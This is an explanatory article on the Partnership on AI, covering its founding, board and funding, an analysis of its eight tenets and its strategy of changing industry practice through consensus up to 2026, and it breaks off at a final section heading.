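# The Partnership on AI's tenets and its strategy of changing industry practice by consensus

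## How the Partnership on AI was founded and is governed

The Partnership on AI (PAI), in full the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, is a nonprofit that brings companies, universities, campaign groups and media organisations together to write guidance on building and using artificial intelligence. Five American technology companies announced it in September 2016. It now has more than 150 member organisations, which it calls partners (older documents say "members"), and employed 28 people in 2024. Partners endorse eight tenets, which are short statements of belief and intent. PAI cannot fine, license or inspect anyone, so any effect it has on the industry depends on companies choosing to change what they do.

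PAI describes itself as multistakeholder, meaning that different kinds of people with a stake in a decision take part in making it. They include the companies that build AI systems, academics, civil society (non-governmental groups that act for a public cause, such as human rights or consumer organisations) and others whom the systems affect. Together, these partners write non-binding guidance, which a company may adopt or ignore without legal or contractual penalty. An organisation that works this way needs to explain why voluntary guidance would change anything. Nonprofits call this explanation a theory of change, and it sets out, step by step, how their activities should lead to the effects they want.

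### The founding

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI (PAI) on 28 September 2016. Parloff reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (2016) that they planned a board of ten, with one seat for each company and the rest for academics and nonprofits. Google's seat was to go to someone from DeepMind, its London AI laboratory. PAI would do research and recommend best practices on issues such as fairness, transparency, privacy and the reliability of AI systems, and it did not intend to lobby governments. Its first co-chairs were Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, according to Conn's *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (2016). SiliconANGLE reported that each founding company was expected to contribute money and research resources.

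The founders talked mostly about trust and shared learning. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, said the partnership would improve customer trust and benefit society. Suleyman said it would help AI teams at different companies share best practices and make it easier for people in other fields to engage with their work. Journalists also saw a commercial motive. Parloff thought the companies wanted, at least in part, to ease public worry about AI, and Vanian (2017), in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*, wrote that these competitors stood to gain by fighting negative attitudes together. That reading is consistent with what the founders said, since customer trust is a commercial asset.

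Apple joined on 27 January 2017 and sent Tom Gruber, who led development of its Siri assistant, to the board. On the same day PAI named six directors from outside the founding companies. MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) reprinted the announcement, which lists them:

- Dario Amodei of OpenAI
- Subbarao Kambhampati of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society
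- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley
- Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
- Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation
- Jason Furman of the Peterson Institute for International Economics

PAI's later accounts blur this sequence. Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Apple among six companies that established PAI in late 2016, and according to the organisation's current governance page, the six nonprofit directors joined "at PAI's inception". A May 2017 press release from PAI, which is closer to the events and fits the news reports, states that it had welcomed both Apple and the six nonprofit directors "earlier this year". So five companies launched PAI, and no nonprofit had a seat on the board for its first four months. The tenets date from those months. PAI made Apple a sixth founder when it joined. There was some basis for this,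 as AppleInsider's *Apple officially named as founding member of Partnership for AI* quotes PAI as saying that Apple had been collaborating with it since before the launch. Lists with seven founders count Google and DeepMind separately.

### Growth in partners

In May 2017 the Partnership on AI admitted 22 organisations. Eight were companies, including Intel, Sony and Salesforce, and 14 were nonprofits, including Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. That autumn it announced 21 more partners, for a total of 53, and hired its first executive director, Terah Lyons, a former technology policy adviser in the Obama White House. By then it had 34 nonprofit or academic partners and 19 companies, though companies held half the board seats.

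PAI had more than 50 partners in April 2018, when Lyons described it to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (*Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, 2018). It had 119 in 2023. Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 128 partners, including 17 that had joined during the year, in 16 countries. Ten more joined in October 2025, and on 6 July 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) reported more than 150.

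The membership behind these totals has changed considerably. Of the eight companies that joined in May 2017, only Intel and Sony appear on the partner list that the Partnership on AI published with its review of 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch are also missing, as is Amnesty International, which joined in autumn 2017. Some of the recent growth comes from a new kind of partner, grant-making foundations. At least seven of them, including Ford and MacArthur, are on this list but were not on the previous year's. The list also counts Google, DeepMind and Google's charitable arm as three partners.

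### The board and its powers

PAI's bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from not-for-profit organisations, according to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*. At first there were six of each, and Google and DeepMind shared a seat, alternating every year. The company directors serve limited terms on behalf of their institutions, according to PAI's November 2018 announcement, *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors*.

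About five years after the founding, PAI changed its bylaws. *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* sets out a plan to grow to 18 directors over three years. The plan keeps the balance between the two sides but opens the company seats to businesses other than the founders, and the bank Capital One has since taken one. For 2024, PAI reported 19 voting directors to the US tax authorities. Since 19 cannot be split evenly, the total probably includes the chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, alongside 18 outside directors.

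For a long time, the chair came from one of the founding companies. Horvitz held the position through 2023, and Jerremy Holland of Apple followed. In 2026 the Partnership on AI appointed Jatin Aythora, the BBC's director of research and development, as chair, with one vice-chair from Capital One and one from the nonprofit sector.

The board's main jobs are to oversee PAI's finances, approve its overall research and strategy, and vote on every application to become a partner. Any company or organisation may apply at any time. PAI says the directors do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. It says this limit is meant to stop them from dictating results, even when a recommendation conflicts with the founding companies' profits. Partners contribute to the work, but no single partner may dictate it.

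Parity means that company directors cannot outvote everyone else. If the board decides by simple majority, it also means that nonprofit directors cannot pass a strategy that all the company directors oppose. The rule against interfering in projects applies only once a project exists. The board approves the research agenda before then, so it can keep a topic off the agenda without breaking the rule.

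The even split is also based on legal form, a rough guide to whose interests a director shares. OpenAI held one of the six nonprofit seats in 2017, although it was an AI developer. When PAI announced its first large group of partners that May, Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017) raised the question of how much influence the nonprofits would have where good practice conflicted with the companies' business.

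### Money and independence

Six corporate donors (Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google with DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft) supported PAI at the start with multi-year grants. Each for-profit partner now contributes annually once the board has admitted it. PAI called these payments membership dues in older documents and calls them charitable contributions on its governance page. Foundations provide most of the remaining funding.

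The central rule is that PAI treats its "primary" corporate funding as general operating support. The company does not tie the money to a project and receives no goods or services in return. This prevents the crudest kind of influence, in which a company pays for a study it expects to like and withholds money from one it does not.

Unearmarked gifts still leave PAI dependent on corporate money, because a company that dislikes PAI's direction can give less next year whether or not its gifts are earmarked. This matters more the larger the corporate share of revenue, which was 80% in 2024 (roughly $7.2 million of $9.02 million). Foundations supplied 14% that year and other sources 6%. For 2025, PAI reports 53% corporate and 47% philanthropic funding. It gives no dollar amounts, so it is unclear whether foundations gave more, companies gave less, or both, and one year is too little to establish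 a trend.

The tax filings also show how much PAI relies on a few large donors. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) includes a test of whether a charity has broad public support. The test adds up the amount each donor gave above 2% of the charity's total support over five years, a threshold of about $700,000 for PAI. From 2020 to 2024, PAI received $33.3 million in contributions, including $15.0 million from large donors above that threshold. These donors gave more than $15.0 million in total, because that figure excludes the first $700,000 from each of them. PAI passed the test with 52% public support, above the required third. The return does not show which of the large donors were companies and which were foundations.

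The founders' early money lasted for years. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, a database entry drawn from tax filings, shows that PAI took in $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018 and spent only $3.8 million. Deficits in each of the next five years reduced its net assets from $13.9 million at the end of 2018 to $6.6 million at the end of 2023. PAI returned to a surplus of about $650,000 in 2024, but its reserve is still only about half what it was at the end of 2018, which leaves it less able to withstand the loss of a donor.

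More foundation money would reduce PAI's reliance on companies. In May 2026 PAI received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled fund whose founders include the Ford and MacArthur foundations (Partnership on AI, 2026). But foundations have their own priorities, and PAI's published rule on earmarking covers only corporate gifts. Foundations have also had people on the board. Sears of MacArthur was vice-chair for years, and an older version of the governance page lists MacArthur as a funder.

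PAI's written conflict-of-interest policy requires directors, officers and key employees to disclose any financial interest in a transaction that PAI is considering. This guards against self-dealing, such as a director steering a contract to their own firm. It protects less against a director going easy on an employer's products, because there may be no transaction to disclose. PAI's tax return lists 17 of its 19 directors as "independent", but on that form the term concerns only a director's pay from, and business dealings with, PAI itself. The 2024 board included employees of Apple, Microsoft and Capital One, so at least one of them must count as independent.

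On 29 October 2025 the Partnership on AI (PAI) launched the SAIGE Council, an expert advisory body, to support the quality and independence of its work. The 13 inaugural members are mostly academics, from fields including economics, philosophy, psychology and computer science. They advise on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), human interaction with AI, environmental impact, democracy and labour. According to Partnership on AI's *SAIGE Council*, they also advise on PAI's new strategic plan.

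The council gives PAI's staff a source of expert opinion besides the partners and the board, but its independence is limited. Its role is advisory, and Finlay, PAI's chief executive, chairs it. One member works at Microsoft. Another, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, was at OpenAI when the council began and had earlier sat on PAI's board for Facebook. In December 2024 the Partnership on AI (2024) set up the council's fund with a gift from Microsoft, a founding company, in honour of Horvitz. Because that gift had a specific purpose, the rule that primary corporate funding comes without earmarks evidently allows additional corporate gifts that are earmarked.

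## The eight tenets and what endorsing them requires

The founding companies published the tenets when they launched PAI. The list in BetaNews' launch report, *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft create Partnership on AI*, matches the *Tenets* page on PAI's older website except for the spelling of one word. The nonprofits that joined later therefore endorsed a text the companies had already published.

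A short preamble expresses the belief that AI can improve people's lives and help with problems such as climate change, food, inequality, health and education. The tenets follow:

| Tenet | Commitment, in paraphrase | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI technologies benefit and empower as many people as possible | "will seek to ensure" |
| 2 | Educate and listen to the public; ask stakeholders for feedback, inform them and answer their questions | "will" |
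| 3 | Open research and discussion on the ethical, social, economic and legal implications of AI | "are committed to" |
| 4 | AI research and development should involve, and be accountable to, a broad range of stakeholders | "believe" |
| 5 | Engage and include people from business, so that the concerns of particular industries get a hearing | "will" |
| 6 | Maximise the benefits of AI and address its potential challenges, in five ways: | "will work to" |
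| 6a | Protect the privacy and security of individuals | "working to" |
| 6b | Understand and respect the interests of everyone whom AI may affect | "striving to" |
| 6c | Keep AI researchers and engineers socially responsible and alert to AI's influence on society | "working to ensure" |
| 6d | AI is robust, reliable and trustworthy, and operates within secure constraints | "ensuring" |
| 6e | Oppose AI that would violate international conventions or human rights; promote safeguards and technologies that do no harm | "opposing", "promoting" |
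| 7 | People should be able to understand and interpret how AI systems operate, for purposes of explaining the technology | "believe" |
| 8 | A culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers | "strive to" |

### Process and technology

Tenets 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 are mainly about process: whom to consult, what to discuss openly and how scientists should work together. Tenets 1, 6 and 7 are mainly about the technology and its effects, although 6c concerns the conduct of researchers and engineers.

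The difference matters because a company can keep a process commitment without changing any product. For example, a company that holds a public meeting about a new app and then releases the app as planned has still kept a commitment to listen to the public.

Tenet 5 promises representation to business, which is odd because companies founded PAI. The tenets also promise to educate and listen to the public and to engage other stakeholders, but business is the only group they promise representation. The founders probably meant the industries that use AI, since Lyons told Congress in 2018 that PAI would consult sectors such as healthcare, financial services and transport. Nonprofits hold half of the board seats because of the bylaws rather than the tenets.

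The commitments about technology cover broad benefit, privacy, security, robustness, human rights and interpretability. Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016) traced some of the ideas to the Hippocratic Oath and to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that keep the robots in his fiction from hurting people. The resemblance is clearest in 6e, which uses the phrase "do no harm". But Asimov's laws forbid robots to do harm, whereas 6e commits members to "promoting" harmless technologies, which a company could do while also selling a harmful one.

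### How firm the wording is

Most of the key words commit members only to effort. A member that agrees to "seek", "work" or "strive" meets that commitment by trying, and a bad outcome does not prove that it failed to try. Tenets 4 and 7 are even weaker because they only state beliefs. A company could sincerely believe that AI systems should be interpretable and still sell one that nobody can interpret.

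Clauses 6d and 6e are the firmest. In 6d, "ensuring" that AI is robust and reliable promises a result, while tenet 1 and 6c soften the same verb with "seek to" and "working to." But 6d doesn't specify a level of reliability or a test for it, so a company and its critics could disagree about whether a given system meets it.

"Opposing" is an action outsiders can observe, and 6e is the only clause that refers to an external standard, that of international conventions and human rights. But human rights treaties mainly bind states, so someone has to judge whether a company's product "would violate" them, and campaigners and companies can disagree, as they have over facial recognition. A promise to oppose such technology is also weaker than a promise not to build it.

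It is also unclear who "we" are. In tenets 2 and 5 the word almost certainly means PAI as an organisation, because a technology company already belongs to the business community and needn't seek representation from it. Tenets 1 and 6 could refer to PAI or to each of its members, which makes a large practical difference. If "we" means PAI, publishing a good report on privacy partly fulfils 6a, but if it means each member, 6a covers the privacy of everyone who uses the members' products.

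PAI has used at least three versions of the sentence that introduces the list, and the wording bears on this question. In a copy of its website text from April 2017, in Institute for Exponential Growth's *Partnership on AI* (2017), the organisation itself shares the tenets. In the appendix to Lyons's testimony a year later, the members "share" them. On the older website, members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" them.

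The website version requires the most of members, because endeavouring to uphold a tenet means trying to act on it, while sharing a tenet means only agreeing with it. It also partly settles who has to act. But it adds one promise of effort to another, so under tenet 1 a member endeavours to uphold a commitment to seek to ensure that AI benefits people.

The last words of tenet 7, "for purposes of explaining the technology", limit it further. A bank that uses an AI system to turn down a loan application can explain the technology by describing in general how the system scores applicants. The applicant may still not know why their application failed, and tenet 7 gives them no way to challenge the decision or have a person review it.

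### What a partner has to do

Lyons told Congress that every organisation in PAI had accepted, "as part of their membership", the premise that a gulf between the developers of AI and the people it affects would limit progress and cause harm. She added that each organisation was committed to maximising AI's benefits while working on its challenges, which is close to the opening of tenet 6. This comes close to making the tenets a condition of membership, but she described no way of checking that members met it.

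PAI's published governance rules contain no test of compliance with the tenets, no duty to report on them, no complaint procedure, and no rule for expelling a partner that ignores them. Its governance page explains how organisations apply and who approves them, but does not mention the tenets. The changes PAI described when it revised its bylaws concerned the size and balance of the board. PAI's bylaws may allow the board to remove a member, as many nonprofits' bylaws do, but neither the governance page nor PAI's description of the revision mentions such a power.

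In *About Us*, Partnership on AI's current introduction to the organisation, the list of what partners "have the opportunity to" do contains no duties. Partners can join working groups, use PAI's research and "amplify" their voice in debates about AI ethics.

Endorsing the tenets creates a moral commitment, and any pressure to keep it comes from reputation. Employees, journalists or other partners can quote the tenets at a company that seems to be breaking them. How much this embarrasses the company depends on how clearly these critics can show a breach.

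Consider a hypothetical case. A company that belongs to PAI releases a language model but refuses to disclose what data it used for training or how the model performed in safety tests. At least six parts of the text bear on this:

- **Tenet 3 (open research).** The commitment is to open research on the *implications* of AI. The company could publish a paper on AI and employment, keep its test results secret and point to the paper.
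- **Tenet 4 (accountability).** This is the critics' best argument, because outsiders can hardly hold a developer to account for risks that they cannot see. But the tenet is a statement of belief, and it does not specify which stakeholders should receive what information. The company could reply that it answers to regulators and customers.
- **Tenet 6a (privacy).** Secrecy about the training data could hide the misuse of personal information. Publishing the data could also expose that information, so both sides can appeal to this clause.
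- **Tenet 6d (robustness).** The company has to ensure that its model is reliable, but it does not have to prove this to anyone. Critics would need evidence of actual failures, and the withheld test results might be the best evidence there is.
- **Tenet 7 (interpretability).** A general account of how language models work would arguably be enough.
- **Tenet 8 (openness among scientists).** Withholding results from other researchers sits badly with a culture of openness. But the company has only undertaken to "strive" for one, and it could cite other work that it has shared.

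The critics could fairly argue that the company was acting against the spirit of tenets 4 and 8, but they could not prove a breach from the wording, and PAI has no published procedure for bringing the case. A breach of tenet 6e would be easier to show, for instance if a partner campaigned for a surveillance system that an international court had already ruled a violation of human rights. Otherwise, outsiders can most easily check tenets 2 and 5, which mostly concern what PAI itself does.

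### The tenets among other AI principles

The tenets were an early public statement about AI ethics. Such statements soon became common, and scholars began to compare them. *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, a 2019 conference paper by Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, examined seven issued between December 2015 and May 2018. These included PAI's tenets and statements from OpenAI, human rights groups (the Toronto Declaration) and Axon, which makes police equipment.

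The method was frame analysis, which looks at what a text presents as the problem and the solution, and what it leaves out. Greene tagged passages by theme, and the other two authors reviewed the themes and noted where the statements diverged. The results depend on how the three interpreted the texts, and some of their interpretations of PAI are better supported than others.

They called the human rights clause, 6e, the only red line that PAI had drawn, which is accurate as a description of the text. They also argued that all seven statements treat AI as inevitable and "better building" as the only ethical option, so the debate is about how to design a system and never whether to build it. Clause 6e is a partial exception, since opposing the *development* of some AI implies that nobody should build it, but their argument holds for anything short of a rights violation.

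PAI has argued against using at least one system. The timeline in *Progress Through Partnership*, PAI's tenth-anniversary page, includes a 2020 publication on why PATTERN, a racially biased risk assessment tool, should not be used. But US federal prisons used PATTERN, so the example does not show that PAI would also object to a partner's product.

Greene and colleagues also criticised the statements for scrutinising design decisions but not business decisions. This criticism fits the tenets, which do not mention business models or the concentration of power in a few companies. They noted that the companies funding PAI dominate the most advanced AI work and often buy up smaller competitors.

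Their reading of tenet 2 is less convincing. They described "the public" as people whom PAI educates and surveys, and "stakeholders" as the scientists, engineers and businesspeople who educate and survey them. The tenet does separate the two groups, but in it "we" educate the public and seek feedback from stakeholders. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that PAI's "other stakeholders" include individual users of AI products.

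Floridi and Cowls (2019) give a more favourable picture in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They took 47 principles from six recent sets, chosen from reputable organisations with at least national scope. They found a large overlap with the four standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. They added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines understanding how a system works with knowing who is responsible for it.

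Floridi and Cowls counted only tenets 1, 6 and 7 as principles for AI and set the other five aside, in part as internal objectives of the organisation. This matches the division between technology and process. Excluding tenet 4 is questionable, because it is about AI research and development in general and is the only tenet to use the word "accountable". Without it, PAI's claim to explicability rests on tenet 7, which covers how a system works but not who is responsible.

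In their table, PAI's tenets cover four of the five principles. The missing one is evidently autonomy, which they found in four documents, none of them PAI's. Indeed, no tenet is about keeping decisions in human hands. By contrast, the Asilomar principles, drawn up around a 2017 conference, leave it to humans to choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI.

Floridi and Cowls are more generous in crediting the tenets with covering justice. The tenets do not contain the words "fairness", "bias" or "discrimination", and Floridi and Cowls do not quote any tenet in their discussion of justice. They may be relying on tenet 1's aim of benefiting as many people as possible, but a technology can benefit most people and still discriminate against a minority.

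The paper's method also makes agreement easy to find. Five headings as broad as "doing good" cover most statements of good intentions, and a document receives the same mark whether its writers "believe" something or promise to ensure it. The paper warns that similar terms often have different meanings in different documents.

Greene and colleagues also studied the principles of a group of researchers on fairness in machine learning, who wrote of "an obligation to report, explain or justify algorithmic decision-making". Tenet 7 is worded less firmly. It covers only explaining, and does not make that an obligation.

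Both papers had an author with links to PAI's founders. Greene's co-author Stark worked at Microsoft Research, and Floridi disclosed funding from Facebook and Google. These links do not explain the papers' different conclusions, since Stark's paper is the more critical of the two. Floridi and Cowls looked for topics that the documents had in common, while Greene and colleagues looked for shared assumptions. Neither paper examined whether the companies that endorsed the tenets behaved any differently.

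### Their standing today

PAI still refers to the tenets, but they are no longer prominent. Its current *About Us* page leads with a mission, a vision and four values (justice, trust, respect and compassion), and does not mention the tenets. The tenets never name justice, but the values are single words and commit partners to even less. The tenth-anniversary timeline also omits the tenets, and describes a 2017 meeting of partners in Berlin as establishing PAI's "core values".

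The Partnership on AI's annual report for 2025 repeats tenet 1 almost word for word as a description of PAI's purpose and credits the partner community with helping PAI to "uphold the tenets that guide us", but it does not list the tenets. The quoted wording also returns the main responsibility for upholding them to PAI, with partners helping, whereas on the older website the members themselves had to uphold them.

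On its anniversary page, PAI now calls for "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept" and announces a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations can report their actions and results. Reporting is by invitation, and PAI expects to open the hub to the public in spring 2027. It is organising the hub around its new strategic plan, with no mention of the tenets.

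## How consensus is meant to change industry practice, from 2016 to 2026

PAI's strategy depends on companies acting on advice that they helped to write. After a forum for partners in Geneva, PAI wrote in *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) that in Swiss government, solutions that come out of slow, inclusive discussion "tend to be ones people actually want to implement". PAI's own approach relies on the same idea.

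The idea is plausible because an engineer who has argued over a recommendation for months will understand it and may feel some loyalty to it. But the engineer's employer has also had months to remove anything it would find expensive. Participants in the same forum heard about a discouraging precedent, the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, which also came out of long consultation with companies and campaigners. PAI reported that many companies have never formally committed to them, and that enforcement is inconsistent even among those that have.

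### The steps from a topic to a changed practice

PAI explains its methods mainly in *Our Process* and *How We Work*. These documents and PAI's practice over the years suggest a chain of seven steps. The last column lists conditions that the chain requires but PAI does not spell out.

| Step | Who takes part | What comes out | What the next step needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a topic | Staff, with advice from partners; the board approves the overall agenda | A subject for a meeting or project | Companies willing to discuss it and share what they know |
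| Convening | Partners, outside experts, people whom AI could harm | A common description of the problem | Enough agreement to write something down |
| Drafting | Staff and interested partners | Recommendations that most of the group can accept | Wording specific enough to act on |
| Publishing | PAI | Guidance for companies, governments or both | A few organisations willing to try it |
| Piloting | Volunteers, from inside and outside PAI | Reports on what worked, then templates and tools | Lessons that hold for organisations that did not volunteer |
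| Adoption | Companies | Changed products or procedures | Evidence of the change that outsiders can see |
| Use by governments | Legislators, regulators, other officials | Policies that draw on the guidance | |

Guidance can skip steps. Some of it goes straight from publication to governments, without any company trying it first.

PAI published its criteria for choosing topics with its 2021 strategic plan. A topic suits a convening if it needs people from several sectors, poses a complex problem on which they may disagree, and calls for the knowledge of AI researchers or company technologists. A workstream is a project on one topic that should end in recommendations or tools. To choose one, PAI asks whether it has the skills, experts and data, whether it has something concrete to say in the public interest, whether the project fits its other work, and whether partners are committed, for example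 through funding or engagement.

Disagreement is a reason to hold a meeting, but a project needs partners' time, often their data and perhaps their money. Partners could therefore discuss a topic that threatened the companies' business without ever producing guidance on it, even if the board did nothing to block it. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because a project that never starts produces no publication.

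Partners can then attend quarterly meetings about PAI's programmes, workshops on particular questions and meetings of the whole membership. PAI also has steering committees, which are smaller groups of invited partners and other experts who meet regularly to inform a programme or workstream.

All this takes time, which large companies can spare more easily than small charities. If the people most likely to object cannot take part, agreement is easier to reach but means less. Lyons told Congress in 2018 that PAI was developing a programme to support civil society groups, because the work was often voluntary. When PAI began the review that led to its 2021 plan, Finlay and Horvitz wrote to partners that it still had work to do to counter "structural power differences" in its community (Partnership on AI's *PAI Begins Strategic 5-Year Review and Requests Partner Input*). In July 2026 PAI acknowledged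 that meetings on AI governance, including its own, often shut out civil society and participants from poorer countries because they take place in expensive cities.

Pilots are the first test of the guidance on working systems. Each participating organisation reviews its current practices, picks the systems it wants to improve, works on them and reports back. PAI collects the feedback, tries to measure the effect and turns the lessons into templates that others can use. In 2022, for example, it ran three pilots of ABOUT ML, its guidance on documenting machine learning systems. The participants were the UN's humanitarian coordination office, the accounting software company Intuit and a smaller firm, Biologit.

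A pilot can expose vague or unworkable advice, but because its participants are volunteers, it cannot show that a reluctant company would follow good advice. None of the three participants in 2022 was a leading developer of large AI models, and such developers probably face the most commercial pressure to keep information secret.

### Drafting amid disagreement

PAI's 2019 report on criminal justice shows what happens when participants disagree about something basic. The report covers risk assessment tools, software that estimates, for example, how likely a defendant is to commit a crime or miss a court date if released before trial. PAI began the work in response to S.B. 10, a California bill that would have required the purchase and use of these tools in pretrial detention decisions. It then widened the project to the whole United States.

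The Partnership on AI (PAI) published its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* on 26 April 2019. PAI's staff wrote it with around 30 to 40 partner organisations, which suggested changes or wrote parts of the text. PAI's working group on fairness, transparency and accountability contributed most. PAI still warned readers not to treat the report as the view of any particular partner, and presented it as a record of what the AI research community thought.

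PAI described serious, unresolved problems of accuracy, validity and bias in the tools and the data behind them, and added that many tools addressed the wrong question or received too little outside scrutiny. Almost all researchers and partners shared these concerns, but they disagreed about whether better tools could ever resolve them.

Peter Eckersley, who helped convene the group at PAI, later wrote on his homepage that the group never agreed on whether it would be appropriate to use such systems in future, but did agree on requirements that the systems would have to meet.

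PAI called the ten requirements "largely unfulfilled" and urged jurisdictions to address them before using the tools further (the report's summary). Some were technical. The training data had to measure what the tool was supposed to predict, which is hard when arrest records show whom the police arrested rather than who committed crimes. Developers also had to measure and reduce bias, and the tools had to show how uncertain their predictions were. Governments had to train the people using the tools, open the tools to independent review and audit them once in use.

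Setting conditions allowed both camps to support the same text. Critics who thought the tools were beyond repair could read the ten requirements as a ban in practice, because they believed no tool would ever meet them, while people who liked the tools could read them as a list of improvements. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that had studied and helped to introduce pretrial risk assessments, took the second view. Four days after publication, in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), it agreed with PAI's principles and argued for validated tools.

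This is a real achievement of consensus, since the requirements were demanding and a court could check several of them. But the recommendations cover only how to build and use a system, although some participants also asked whether to build one at all. Greene and colleagues had found that question missing from statements on AI ethics.

The choice of subject probably helped. VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI algorithms aren't ready to automate pretrial bail hearings* called the report one of PAI's first public and declarative acts, and noted that sales of facial recognition by Microsoft and Amazon had been getting more headlines. Alice Xiang, a researcher at PAI, said the focus on criminal justice was deliberate. But the report's conditions fell mostly on courts, legislators and the suppliers of court software, so it is little evidence of whether the founding companies would accept equally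 strict conditions on their own main products.

In March 2020 Attorney General William Barr issued a memo listing six factors for deciding which federal prisoners should have priority for home confinement during the COVID-19 pandemic. One was the prisoner's score in PATTERN, a tool that predicts the risk of rearrest, and anyone who scored above "minimum" risk would not get priority. The government had developed PATTERN under a 2018 law on criminal justice reform, and Cyphert (2020), in *Reprogramming Recidivism*, described its use in the pandemic as unexpected.

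Fogliato, Xiang and Chouldechova opposed this in *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used* on 30 April 2020. According to the Partnership on AI's *Taking a stand against AI misuse*, an earlier version of PATTERN rated 7% of Black men as minimum risk, compared with 30% of white men. The government updated the tool in January 2020, so the gap may have been different by that spring. Koepke records in *Why PATTERN shouldn't determine "priority release" during COVID* that more than 150 organisations also objected, asking Barr to withdraw the guidance.

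The Partnership on AI (PAI) published the paper with a notice that it did not reflect the views of any particular member, but PAI's anniversary page lists it under the heading "PAI takes a stand against AI misuse". Three named researchers could respond within weeks and say plainly that prisons should not use the tool in this way, whereas the 2019 group had to satisfy dozens of organisations and could agree only on conditions.

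### How PAI restated the strategy

In 2018 Lyons described PAI's working groups and its hope of shaping "practices, norms, expectations, and behavior" in AI development, but not the steps that would lead from one to the other. The working groups were "the main bodies" through which PAI would examine best practices. Partners chose which to join, and each group had one co-chair from a company and one from a nonprofit, a balance much like the board's. The first three groups, with more than 120 members between them, covered labour and the economy, safety-critical AI, and fairness, transparency and accountability.

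She said little about what would connect the two. PAI would recommend best practices and pay for independent studies, but she did not mention pilots or any way to tell whether companies had changed. Only one of PAI's four goals, the one on best practices, was directly about how companies build AI. The others were to provide a forum for discussion, improve public understanding and encourage socially beneficial uses. Some vagueness was natural, since the working groups had barely started.

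The 2021 plan was more definite. After consulting its partners, then almost 100 organisations, PAI chose three "results" by which to measure its own success over five years:

- timely international convenings, including experts and the people whom AI is most likely to harm
- influential, high-quality tools and recommendations
- public reports that demonstrate progress in partners' practice and policy, and in public policy and understanding

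PAI also named four wider outcomes it intended to contribute to: an inclusive international community of partners, a better-informed public, new public policies, and changes in practice among partners and others.

PAI can reasonably judge itself by its meetings and publications, which it controls far more than it controls Microsoft's products. But by that standard it could succeed even if companies didn't change their practices. The progress reports were supposed to address this problem, as they were the only one of the three results that required PAI to find out whether anyone had acted on its advice.

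In 2026 PAI shortened the theory of change to a path from "Discovery and Guidance" through "Scale and Impact". "Scale" is the important addition, because a pilot involves one organisation and the 2021 plan did not explain how a few pilots would change an industry. PAI has so far published little about how guidance will move through this stage.

The strategic plan for 2027–2031 may explain more. PAI adopted it in 2026 and promised to release it in full that August, but by late November no post on its blog had announced the release (Partnership on AI's *Latest Posts*). According to the anniversary page, the plan has five priorities, centres on trust in the AI value chain (the series of organisations that supply, build and use AI systems), and emphasises human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. On 8 October, PAI took a step in that direction by launching work on AI and psychological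 well-being and announcing eight new partners in that field.

### Progress reports and the search for proof

When PAI announced its new measurement projects in July 2026, Finlay said that responsible AI had enough principles but lacked "proof", by which she meant a verified, shared baseline of good practice (Partnership on AI).

She was speaking about the whole field, but PAI had promised five years earlier to issue regular public reports on progress among its partners, who include many of the largest AI developers. If those reports had shown clearly what the partners were doing, the field would have had at least the beginnings of a baseline. However, PAI promised case studies in the 2021 plan, and these can be useful without proving much about the industry as a whole.

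PAI has published case studies by organisations that supported its guidance on synthetic media, describing how they applied it. In 2026 it also released a report on how well 13 providers of foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models on which others build products) document the effects of those models after release. Its researchers, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Unlike with case studies, a company cannot avoid a bad result in this kind of review by declining to take part, but the review can cover only what companies have made public.

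The two new projects are the Global AI Progress Hub and an annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*. As planned, the Hub was still closed to the public in late November 2026. The report will assess whether the actions that organisations describe in the Hub have had real-world results. A working group of people from inside and outside PAI will guide the report's methods and editorial direction.

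If it works, the Hub will make it easier to compare organisations and to follow them over time. The main difficulty is that organisations choose whether to contribute and what to include. A company that has quietly dropped a safety practice has little reason to report it. The annual report will have the same bias if it draws only on the Hub. Finlay called for a *verified* baseline, but PAI's announcement describes no check on individual entries.

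The first contributors that PAI named were BBC StoryWorks, which had already made a video series with PAI, and a project on "middle powers" at the think tank New America. Neither is an AI developer reporting on its own models. A stronger start would be an entry in which a large developer names a specific change, the date it took effect and evidence outsiders could examine. Partners are also helping to pay for the work, so PAI will be assessing some of its own funders.

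### From avoiding lobbying to proposing rules

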